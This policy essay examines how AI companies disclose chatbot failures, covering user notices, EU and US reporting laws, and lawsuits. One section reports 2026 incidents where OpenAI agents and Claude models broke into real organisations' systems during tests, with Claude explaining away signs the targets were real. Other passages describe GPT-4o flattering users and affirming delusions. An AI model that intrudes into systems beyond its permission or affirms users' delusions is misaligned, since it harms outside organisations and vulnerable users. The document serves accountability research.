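OpenAI had published the August post earlier than planned because of what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, but it did not examine any of those cases in the post. In February 2026, after a California court grouped several mental health lawsuits together, the company asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerged in court and said that early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That may well be true, but a lawsuit can take years and may end in a settlement with no explanation of what happened. Anything a company writes about a case can also become evidence against it.

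Steven Adler's study of Allan Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT may be the closest thing to a post-mortem of one user's case. But Adler had left OpenAI, and explaining how the company's training and monitoring had allowed the conversation to continue for weeks would require OpenAI's own records.

### How companies investigated the 2026 break-ins

AI developers have recently shown that they can investigate individual conversations in great detail. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own tests and found that its Claude models had also broken into real organisations' systems.

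| | GPT-4o update | OpenAI agents | Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | OpenAI | OpenAI, and separately METR with a researcher from Redwood Research | Anthropic, with a separate METR investigation agreed |
| Outsiders' access | None mentioned | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts and talks with nine researchers | Transcripts and staff, for an initial eight weeks |
| Scale of the failure | No figure for people affected | About 1,200 agents, of which roughly 700 joined the attack | Four incidents, involving seven test runs |
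| Transcripts published | None | Short excerpts | One long transcript |

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave the three investigators unredacted transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and about $400,000 worth of free use of its models to analyse them. METR took no payment. It had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, such as which models were involved, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide their actions.

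The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions. It stood by its conclusions and stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them, except where noted.

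OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which turned out to be incomplete. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then substantially revised its report. An investigation of psychological harm could easily have the same problem if the developer chose which of a user's conversations to hand over.

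Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's own review of 141,006 test runs, which started on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic published the report on 30 July, invoking "a blameless postmortem culture", and described the events as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models' values. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that they had believed this.

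In September Anthropic partly withdrew that explanation. Its researchers had rerun sections of the incidents with altered evidence to see whether the models acted differently. They concluded that Claude had tended to explain away signs that the targets were real and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. While gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, it had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

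Anthropic also published the kind of follow-up that is missing for GPT-4o. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes made in the month after the first report. The September assessment included a simulated version of one incident, in which the model responsible for the incident took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Those results are still worrying, but they let readers see what had improved and what had not. METR doesn't appear to have published its own findings on the Claude incidents yet.

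Outside scrutiny of AI agents has continued to grow. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log every such incident and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation. METR's president, Chris Painter, described the incidents to a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*).

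Privacy explains part of the difference in treatment. A user's conversation about suicide is highly private, whereas a test transcript belongs to the developer and includes no details of anyone's private life. It is also easier to establish that an agent entered a computer system than that a chatbot made someone ill. But a user or bereaved family can consent to an investigation, and one outsider has already read Brooks's conversation carefully.

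An outside team could adapt METR's questions to a case like his. It would ask which model version he used, what the chatbot had stored about him, when its replies began to support the delusion, whether safety software flagged the conversation and whether anyone at OpenAI read the flag. The team would need a psychiatrist as well as AI researchers. It could answer all these questions without deciding whether ChatGPT caused his illness.

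### Breach notices and the Flo message

A post-mortem on a company's website reaches people who look for it, while a breach notice goes directly to the people whose personal data was obtained or shared without permission. The notice normally describes what data was involved, when the breach happened and what the recipient can do, such as change a password or watch for fraud.

Stephanie Nguyen and her co-authors at Georgetown Law modeled their chatbot notices on a case that the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, brought against the period-tracking app Flo. Flo had told users it would keep their health information private, but shared it with companies including Facebook and Google. The FTC (2021) alleged that Flo stopped only after a news article exposed the practice in February 2019. Hundreds of users complained. The settlement required Flo to notify affected users and instruct the companies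 that had received the data to destroy it.

The notice was pre-written, and Flo had to show it "clearly and conspicuously", according to the law blog Inside Privacy. It explained what information Flo had disclosed and described the settlement. The FTC's *Flo Health, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2021) opened the proposed settlement to public comment for 30 days before the agency made it final. Fixed wording prevents a company from hiding bad news in a product update, and a comment period would let psychiatrists and former patients object to a badly worded chatbot notice before users saw it.

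The agency's commissioners disagreed about what such a notice is for. *Joint Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra and Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter* (2021) argued that users who know about a broken promise can change how they use an app, switch to another or warn other people. It also argued that people deserve "the dignity of knowing what happened". Another commissioner, Noah Phillips, wanted to limit notices to cases where they help people protect themselves. He pointed out that many people don't read notices and that a notice doesn't compensate anybody. Chopra and Slaughter agreed on both points but thought Flo's users could still act on the information.

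A chatbot notice could meet Phillips's stricter test. Someone who stopped taking medication, left a partner or invested savings after a chatbot encouraged it could reconsider the decision or discuss it with someone else. The dignity argument also applies to people who have recovered. A clear reply from OpenAI might have meant a lot to Brooks even though his crisis was over.

But Flo's message was much simpler than the one the Georgetown paper proposes. Flo could look up whose data it had shared, and the same text was true for all of them. To give each user specific examples of harmful replies, a chatbot company would first have to find that person's conversations and judge which replies were harmful.

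### Whom to notify, and when

OpenAI could have notified users about the GPT-4o update without judging anyone's mental state, by sending a short message to everyone who had used the model between the start of the release and the end of the rollback. The message could have explained that ChatGPT had been too quick to agree with people, and suggested that they check any important decision based on its advice with someone they trusted. OpenAI did not mention such a message in its 2 May account.

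A message like this is cheap to send and respects privacy. OpenAI could have sent it almost at once, since it knew by Sunday 27 April that the model was misbehaving. But most recipients would have used ChatGPT only for impersonal tasks, such as finding a recipe. If they got similar messages every month, they would soon ignore them, as Phillips feared. General notices therefore make most sense for a clearly dated failure that affected much of the service.

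A targeted notice would reach fewer people but be wrong about more of them. If a company notified everyone flagged in the invented example of screening for psychosis or mania, it would wrongly tell about 400,000 people that their conversations had shown signs of serious mental illness. It should instead search for the chatbot's bad replies, have trained staff check the results, and send notices only in the cases they confirm.

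OpenAI's safety summaries suggest that finding people at risk is becoming easier. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. That may be accurate enough to make a chatbot more careful in its next reply, but a letter about somebody's mental health still needs a person to check it.

Checking takes time, so a 24-hour deadline would work badly for individual notices. Three days after identifying the incidents, Anthropic contacted its evaluation partner and the three organisations its models had broken into, although it couldn't immediately reach one of the organisations. A company's security staff can also handle an incomplete first message and wait for corrections, but a chatbot user who is losing touch with reality may not be able to. If the user still seems to be in danger, the chatbot should give a crisis referral immediately, and the explanation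 of what went wrong can wait.

### Whether a notice could make things worse

Nguyen and her colleagues don't discuss how a delusional or suicidal person might react to a notice. A man who believes that a technology company is watching him might take the notice as confirmation, since it would show that a technology company had examined his conversations. Someone convinced of a world-changing discovery might decide that the company was trying to suppress it. Grandiose and persecutory beliefs were both common in the Human Line Project reports, so a company would have to plan for such reactions.

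Including specific examples in a notice can also be dangerous. If a chatbot encouraged a suicidal woman to believe that her family would be better off without her, a notice quoting that reply would show it to her again, perhaps when she was alone. A user who depends on a companion chatbot might also read the notice as a threat to take the chatbot away.

Not notifying users also has risks. People who never learn that the chatbot was malfunctioning may continue to rely on what it told them, and their doctors may not know to ask about it. Nobody can yet say which danger is greater, because these arguments rest on plausible reactions rather than trials of notices. Clinicians and people who have recovered from chatbot-related delusions could test different wordings before a company needs them.

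Until then, the safest design is probably a neutral first message with no quotations and no suggestion that the recipient is ill. It could describe the fault, give the dates and offer a way to ask for more. Users could then choose when to read the replies in question and download them for a doctor or therapist. The message should come by email or appear in the account settings, where the user can verify it, rather than as a reply in the chat. Brooks had already received false assurances in the chat, so a real message there would have looked much like them.

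When the user can't judge the message, notifying a relative instead may help. In February 2026, OpenAI planned to let adults name a trusted contact who would be notified when the user might need support, and parents could already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. These alerts cover the user's condition but not the chatbot's failures, though the same channel could be used to report failures if the user had agreed in advance.

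Consent to notify a contact should be specific. A woman who names her brother for emergencies has not necessarily agreed to let him read her conversations, and he may be one of the people she fears, with or without good reason. A notice to a contact should therefore leave out the transcript. If the user has died, the company could offer the family an explanation and let them decide whether to see the conversation, unless the user had asked to keep it private.

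## What the law already requires companies to report

OpenAI published its account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and later its estimates of how many users were in crisis, though no law required it to. Newer laws would change little. As of December 2026, only the European Union's rules for the most powerful AI models could plausibly require a company to report one adult's delusion, and the public would not see the report. The US state laws described here cover catastrophes, crisis referrals and children, but not an adult who becomes delusional without mentioning suicide.

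| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who reports, and when | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, "without undue delay" after a serious incident | The EU's AI Office | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In force, but with almost nobody to bind until December 2027 | Makers of high-risk systems, within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident | A national regulator or the AI Office | Nothing |
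| California SB 53 | In force | Developers of frontier models, within 15 days of a critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, within 72 hours of a safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office |
| California SB 243 | In force, with reports from 1 July 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots, once a year | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention | The number of crisis referrals, and the company's protocols |
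| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | Start 1 January 2027 | Operators of companion chatbots, once a year | No agency, because companies post the report online | Much the same as in California |
| California SB 1119 | Starts 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Operators that admit children, "as soon as practicable" after a child's death or serious self-harm | A parent | A summary of a safety audit, from about 2029 |

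### The European Union's two reporting duties

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an event or malfunction involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to outcomes such as death, serious harm to a person's health or serious damage to property. The definition does not limit health to physical health, and the Act's preamble mentions psychological harm among the dangers of AI. A psychosis that puts someone in hospital should therefore count, although no court seems to have ruled on this.

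The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 that might have settled this. It released a draft for comment that September (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025), but no final version seems to have followed.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or the "reasonable likelihood" of one. They have at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, they must report as soon as they suspect a causal link, and within ten days. The limit for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days.

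The 15-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of a serious incident, and an event only counts as one if the AI system helped to cause it. A company that never investigates a complaint could therefore argue that it never became aware of a serious incident, and so the deadline never started.

Two other parts of Article 73 would be useful in chatbot cases. A company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. That would help with the unannounced updates that make chatbot failures hard to reproduce.

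But ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education and policing, along with regulated products such as some medical devices. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products. It did not change the start date of Article 73, so the reporting duty has formally applied since August 2026, even though no systems count as high-risk yet. Systems already on the market before the new dates will be covered only if their makers substantially modify them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

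The amendment also changed who gets the reports. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system built on it will generally report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. An app maker using another company's model will normally report to the regulator in the country where the incident happened.

Article 55 matters more for chatbots such as ChatGPT. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible fixes. The duty began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore it.

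Article 55 of the AI Act doesn't specify a number of days for reporting or a standard of proof, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models does. Companies that sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Meta refused, so it has to show compliance in some other way.

The Code gives developers 15 days to report serious harm to a person's health, expressly including mental health, and 10 days to report a death. A developer must report if it establishes, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm, even indirectly. The report goes only to the regulator and must identify the model, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. A fuller version, similar to a post-mortem, also analyzes the root cause.

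"Reasonable likelihood" is a fairly low standard, and a transcript in which a chatbot confirms a delusion hundreds of times would arguably meet it. But the developer decides whether it does, and could argue that the user was already falling ill and would have been hospitalized anyway. Drug companies have no such discretion over serious, unexpected cases.

Nobody outside the AI Office and the companies can tell whether any developer has filed a report about a delusion or a suicide. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports or even count them.

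### Laws about catastrophes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The term covers deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

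The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A sycophantic model could conceivably contribute to serious illness in more than 50 people, but it would do so over months, in thousands of separate conversations, rather than in a single incident. The law also requires the catastrophe to come about in particular ways, which include help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out with little human oversight, but not flattery.

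New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar purpose but a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A developer could comply with both laws even if its chatbot reinforced delusions every day.

### California's yearly count of crisis referrals

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) comes much closer to covering psychological harm. It applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity.

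The definition probably includes ChatGPT. Two lawyers at the firm ZwillGen write in *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) that it is likely to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how the company markets it. *AB 1988* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, names ChatGPT and Gemini as models that can be companion chatbots, though neither opinion binds a court.

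Since 1 January 2026 operators have needed a protocol to keep their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must give a crisis referral. From 1 July 2027 each operator must also report once a year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's public health department. The report contains three things:

- how many crisis referrals the operator issued in the previous calendar year
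- its protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for preventing the chatbot from replying about suicidal thoughts or actions

The first reports should therefore cover 2026. The office will post data from them on its website.

The report must not include anything else. The ban on users' names and other identifiers is sensible, since the numbers concern people in crisis. But SB 243 also excludes harmless totals that would make the count meaningful, such as how many people used the chatbot. Stranger still, it requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't let them include the results in the report, so an operator would have to publish them separately.

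The required reports don't cover delusions or dependence. They also leave out what happened to users, because the law requires operators to count what the chatbot displayed. Users injured because an operator broke the law can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but the operator doesn't have to report the injury to the state.

California has stricter disclosure rules for stolen data than for psychological harm from chatbots. SB 446, which the Governor of California (2025) announced alongside SB 243, gives companies 30 days to notify customers of a data breach. SB 243 has no equivalent requirement for cases where a chatbot has encouraged a user to self-harm.

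### Why more referrals could be good or bad news

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in 2026, and 0.25 percent of them, or 25,000 people, express suicidal thoughts. The software recognises 40 percent of these people and shows each of them one referral, so the company reports 10,000 referrals. The next year it reports 20,000. Any of these changes could explain the increase:

| | Users | Users who express suicidal thoughts | Share the software recognises | Referrals reported | People it misses |
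|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 million | 25,000 (0.25%) | 40% | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| 2027, if distress doubles | 10 million | 50,000 (0.5%) | 40% | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 2027, if detection improves | 10 million | 25,000 (0.25%) | 80% | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 2027, if the number of users doubles | 20 million | 50,000 (0.25%) | 40% | 20,000 | 30,000 |

The public would see the same two numbers in every case. If detection improved, the company would have done what the law is meant to encourage and missed two-thirds fewer people. If distress doubled, there may be a serious problem, perhaps with the chatbot or the economy.

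A fall in referrals is just as ambiguous. If the software got worse and recognised only 20 percent of the original 25,000 people, the company would report 5,000 referrals and might look safer.

False alarms make the total even harder to interpret. If the software also showed a hotline number to 0.1 percent of users who had expressed no such thoughts, it would add almost 10,000 referrals in 2026, doubling the total. The reports also count referrals rather than people, so a company that repeats the message whenever the subject comes up will report more referrals than a company that shows it once a day.

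Companies would fix most of this by also reporting how many people used the chatbot, how many different people got a referral, and what share of suicidal messages their software caught in a test. None of these figures would identify anyone. Even without them, the protocols may show a change in detection if companies describe them precisely enough to compare from year to year.

### Oregon and Washington

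Oregon and Washington have followed California in requiring a yearly count. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026), which rates Washington's law as the most prescriptive of the three states' and California's as the most limited. The main change in reporting is that companies will post their figures online instead of sending them to a state agency, as Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* explains. An earlier draft of Oregon's bill would have required companies to send the report to the state's health authority.

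Publishing directly is quicker, but no public health official has to receive the numbers or ask about them. Anyone who wants to compare companies will have to find each company's report.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires companies to report the previous calendar year's referrals by 31 December each year. The first report, due at the end of 2027, would therefore cover 2026, before the law took effect. Companies need not report figures for 2027 until the end of 2028. Unlike California, Oregon bars only personal information from the reports, so companies could add the number of users or an estimate of how many people their software missed.

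Oregon's law also covers fewer products. It applies only to systems designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics and keeping up a personal dialogue. A companion app would probably meet all these conditions, but the developer of a general assistant that mostly waits for questions could argue that its product doesn't. Oregon does require more after the first referral. The company's protocol must set out, based on clinical expertise, how the chatbot should respond if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish that protocol.

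### Adam's Law

California went further in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. Several provisions of the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), resemble the disclosure practices the state attorneys general asked for, but they protect only users under 18.

From July 2027, an operator that admits children must have a public channel for outsiders to report incidents involving a risk to a child. A teacher who sees a worrying conversation on a pupil's phone could use it. The law does not require the operator to reply, keep a log or fix anything. Only public prosecutors can enforce the channel requirement, although a harmed child can sue over several of the law's other protections.

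If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable. It must also keep the relevant conversations for at least three years in an exportable form. Such records would have been valuable in several of the existing lawsuits. But the operator doesn't have to keep a working copy of the model, so investigators could read the conversations but not rerun them.

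The duty to report depends on what the operator knows. Parents usually learn of a death before the operator does, and the operator may not accept that its chatbot played a part.

Adam's Law requires an operator to assess the risk of severe psychological or emotional harm to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The operator must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from flattering users excessively, claiming to be conscious or encouraging users to rely on it for emotional support. Independent auditors will check compliance, starting by 2029 for most large operators. Companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

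The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state attorney general will get a longer summary and can demand the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. According to bill summaries collected by CalMatters (2026), earlier drafts would have required the auditor to send every report to the attorney general, and the attorney general to publish a yearly report on the audits. The California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an analysis of an earlier version, also describes a planned process for qualified researchers. Legislators removed all of these provisions before the bill passed.

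The requirement for the attorney general to open a channel for complaints about companion chatbots by January 2028 remains. This may be the most useful provision for adults, because it isn't limited to harm to children. It would be the nearest thing in US law to the UK's Yellow Card scheme for medicines, though the attorney general would not have to analyse the complaints for patterns or publish them.

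### Bills that failed

A California bill called the PAUSE Act (GovBuddy, *AB 1988*, 2026) would have required more informative reports. Operators would have had to search conversations for "credible crisis expressions", meaning statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others. After a second one within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. From 2028, operators would have had to report every crisis expression they detected, what they did about it and how long each pause lasted.

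Unlike a referral count, these records would have shown whether a person at the company looked at a case. They would still have left out most delusions. The committee's analysis of the bill discusses delusions and sycophancy at length and quotes the attorneys general's letter. But the bill would have applied to a user who believed he had discovered a formula that would save the world only if he also threatened to hurt someone.

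The Assembly passed the bill, but its author cancelled three Senate hearings, the last on 26 June 2026, and it seems to have died when the legislative session ended. Another California bill on children and companion chatbots also stalled. According to LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026), the senator behind Adam's Law had that bill moved to the inactive file on 30 August, shortly before his own bill became law.

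Two Senate bills introduced in 2025 address psychological harm but would not require companies to report it. The GUARD Act would ban companion chatbots for minors and allow fines for knowingly or recklessly offering a chatbot that encourages suicide. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue the developers of defective AI systems, and its definition of harm includes mental anguish and emotional distress. A lawsuit under that law could force a company to hand over documents, but only years after the harm. A third 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, mainly for dangers such as loss of control. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

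### One case under each law

Suppose a 38-year-old bookkeeper talks to a popular general-purpose chatbot every evening for five months. She comes to believe that her employer is sending her secret messages through the company's invoices. The chatbot agrees and helps her decode them. She stops sleeping and ends up in a psychiatric hospital. She never mentions suicide. In December 2026 her husband emails the transcript to the developer.

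| Law | Would the developer have to report her case? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Probably, within 15 days under the Code, if she lives in the EU | Serious harm to mental health counts, and the transcript makes a causal link reasonably likely |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | A general chatbot is not a high-risk system |
| California SB 53 | No | Nobody died, and nothing catastrophic happened |
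| New York RAISE Act | No | It has not started, and it concerns catastrophes |
| California SB 243 | No | She never expressed suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot issued no referral to count |
| Oregon SB 1546 and Washington HB 2225 | No | They have not started, and they also count only crisis referrals |
| California SB 1119 | No | She is an adult |

If she had told the chatbot that she wanted to die and it had shown her a hotline number, California's yearly total would have gone up by one. The total would not include any record that she had become delusional, that the chatbot had encouraged her delusions, or that she was hospitalized.

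Her age would make little difference. If she were 16 and the same thing happened after July 2027, Adam's Law would give her parents a way to report it to the company and might let them sue. But the duty to notify parents afterward covers only death and serious self-harm, so a hospital stay for psychosis would not trigger it.

A death would shorten the EU deadline to ten days. If an adult user in California died by suicide after months of such conversations, none of these laws would require the company to report the death.

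## Why companies do not disclose, and what could change that

A company that publishes an honest account of a chatbot failure gives its opponents in court something to quote. It may also expose its users' private lives, and it will probably look worse than competitors that published nothing. Nobody outside the company has the job of receiving such accounts, checking them and publishing the lessons. These are understandable reasons for caution, but chatbot companies that stayed silent have still been sued.

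### Where the lawsuits stand

As of 25 October 2026, no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen's review of court records for an app maker's website (*ai chatbot lawsuits*, 2026). But the number of cases is growing fast. Frances and Pierre (2026), two psychiatrists, counted at least ten lawsuits against OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI by the end of 2025, involving ten users, seven of whom had died by suicide. By October 2026, the campaigning law group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed about 16 lawsuits against OpenAI alone, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

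| Lawsuits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megan Garcia and other families against Character.AI and Google | Settled, and permanently dismissed in October |
| Users and families against OpenAI in California's courts | Twelve cases joined in San Francisco in February, with no trial date announced |
| A federal suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide | Going ahead after a judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it |
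| Florida and eight other states against OpenAI | No rulings yet |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | Unredacted complaint filed in October |

The San Francisco cases matter most for adults. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes Allan Brooks's suit. The judge paused all twelve cases until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the federal judge declined to pause it because the state cases were not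 expected to resolve all of its claims.

The most important ruling so far came in Garcia's case in May 2025, when Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. She also held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects she mentioned included a lack of reporting tools. If a company avoids building a complaints channel because complaints create evidence, a plaintiff may therefore be able to use the lack of a channel as evidence against it.

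Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Other companies' lawyers will surely notice this. But the company also said AI entertainment had been expensive to develop, so the lawsuits may not have been the main cause. The lawsuits were also not prompted by disclosure. Garcia sued over her son's conversations.

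### What the lawsuits have revealed

Litigation has revealed some facts that the companies had not published. A Reuters report, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026), describes the fuller complaint. A Chinese account of the same story, *Character.AI 再遭指控被指输出有害建议* (杨, 2026), adds that a user wrote to the company's support centre in March 2025 about a chatbot's abusive replies. A public complaints log of the kind the state attorneys general asked for would have counted that message more than a year earlier.

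Each side in a lawsuit chooses what to reveal. Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both could be true, but neither shows how the chatbot behaved across the whole conversation. A neutral investigator would publish both numbers along with the total number of messages.

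A settlement usually ends fact-finding, as it did in Garcia's case. Wei and Heim cite research on manufacturers that used confidential settlements and broad court secrecy orders to keep product defects from the public. Florida, where Garcia sued, has a law that voids agreements concealing a "public hazard", but nobody seems to have tested it in a chatbot case.

The states' October lawsuits against OpenAI show how disclosure can both hurt and help a company. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which supports lawyers' advice to stay silent. But the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, and that charge would be harder to bring against a company that had published its failure rates. Such a company might still be liable for selling a dangerous product.

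### When a court can demand an internal review

In a US civil case, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, a process called discovery. A company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and can usually withhold "work product", meaning material prepared because of a lawsuit it faces or expects. These protections don't cover an ordinary post-mortem by engineers.

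Capital One learned in 2020 that hiring a law firm does not necessarily change this. A hacker had stolen the personal data of about 100 million Americans from the bank, which already had a contract with the security company Mandiant to investigate such incidents. After the theft, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work, but with the report going to the lawyers. Customers suing the bank asked for that report.

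A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, and a district judge upheld the order. The test was whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report even without a lawsuit, and the bank couldn't show that the report would have been different. The bank had first paid for the work from a budget for essential business expenses, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

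Target did better in 2015 by running two investigations of its data breach. One team worked out what had happened so that Target could run its business, and the other advised its lawyers. A court let Target keep most of the second team's work private.

These rulings encourage companies to write less. Engineers learn most from a frank report that circulates widely, but wide circulation was part of the evidence against Capital One's claim. Wei and Heim warn that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. For a chatbot company, that could mean never writing down why nobody acted on a flagged conversation.

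The best approach is for companies to separate the facts from the legal advice. Privilege protects what a company tells its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff can usually obtain the model version, the dates, the earlier complaints and the test results even if a post-mortem omits them, so the company gives up little by publishing them. Its lawyers can assess liability in a separate document. It is still hard to publish an explanation of why the company released a faulty model, because both engineers and plaintiffs want to read that most.

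### Whether a fix counts as an admission

Companies also worry that fixing a chatbot will look like admitting that it was defective. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence partly addresses this worry. If a company makes a change that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the plaintiff cannot use the change to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, a company might leave a danger in place until the trial ended.

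The protection is narrow. A plaintiff can still use the fix as evidence for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or showing that a fix was possible if the company denies it. The rule limits what a jury hears but doesn't stop the plaintiff from obtaining the documents. Many courts also apply it only to the fix itself and admit evidence of the investigation that led to it.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury, which causes a particular problem for chatbots. Suppose a sycophantic model helps put one user in hospital in March, the developer changes it in April, and a second user falls ill in June because the change was incomplete. The rule would keep the April change out of the first user's case but not the second's. A developer that updates its model every few weeks will nearly always have made some relevant change before a given user's crisis. Brooks's crisis, for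 example, began just after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update.

State courts use their own versions of the rule. California's version bars the use of later fixes to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court decided in 1974 that it does not apply to strict liability, which can make a maker liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The twelve coordinated lawsuits are in California, and according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, they all allege that GPT-4o is a defective product. OpenAI's published list of changes could therefore be shown to a jury there.

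### Protecting reports in hospitals and aviation

Congress has sometimes accepted limits on what information plaintiffs or regulators can use in order to learn from accidents. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from discovery. The three best-known US schemes differ in what they protect.

| Scheme | Who supplies the information | What it protects | What others can still use |
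|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Hospitals and clinicians, who report to approved safety organisations | The reports and the analysis of them, in nearly all legal proceedings | Medical records, and documents kept for other purposes |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff | The reporter's identity, and the reporter from some penalties | Information about accidents and crimes |
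| National Transportation Safety Board | The board's own investigators | The board's conclusions, which courts cannot admit in suits for damages | The facts the investigators collected |

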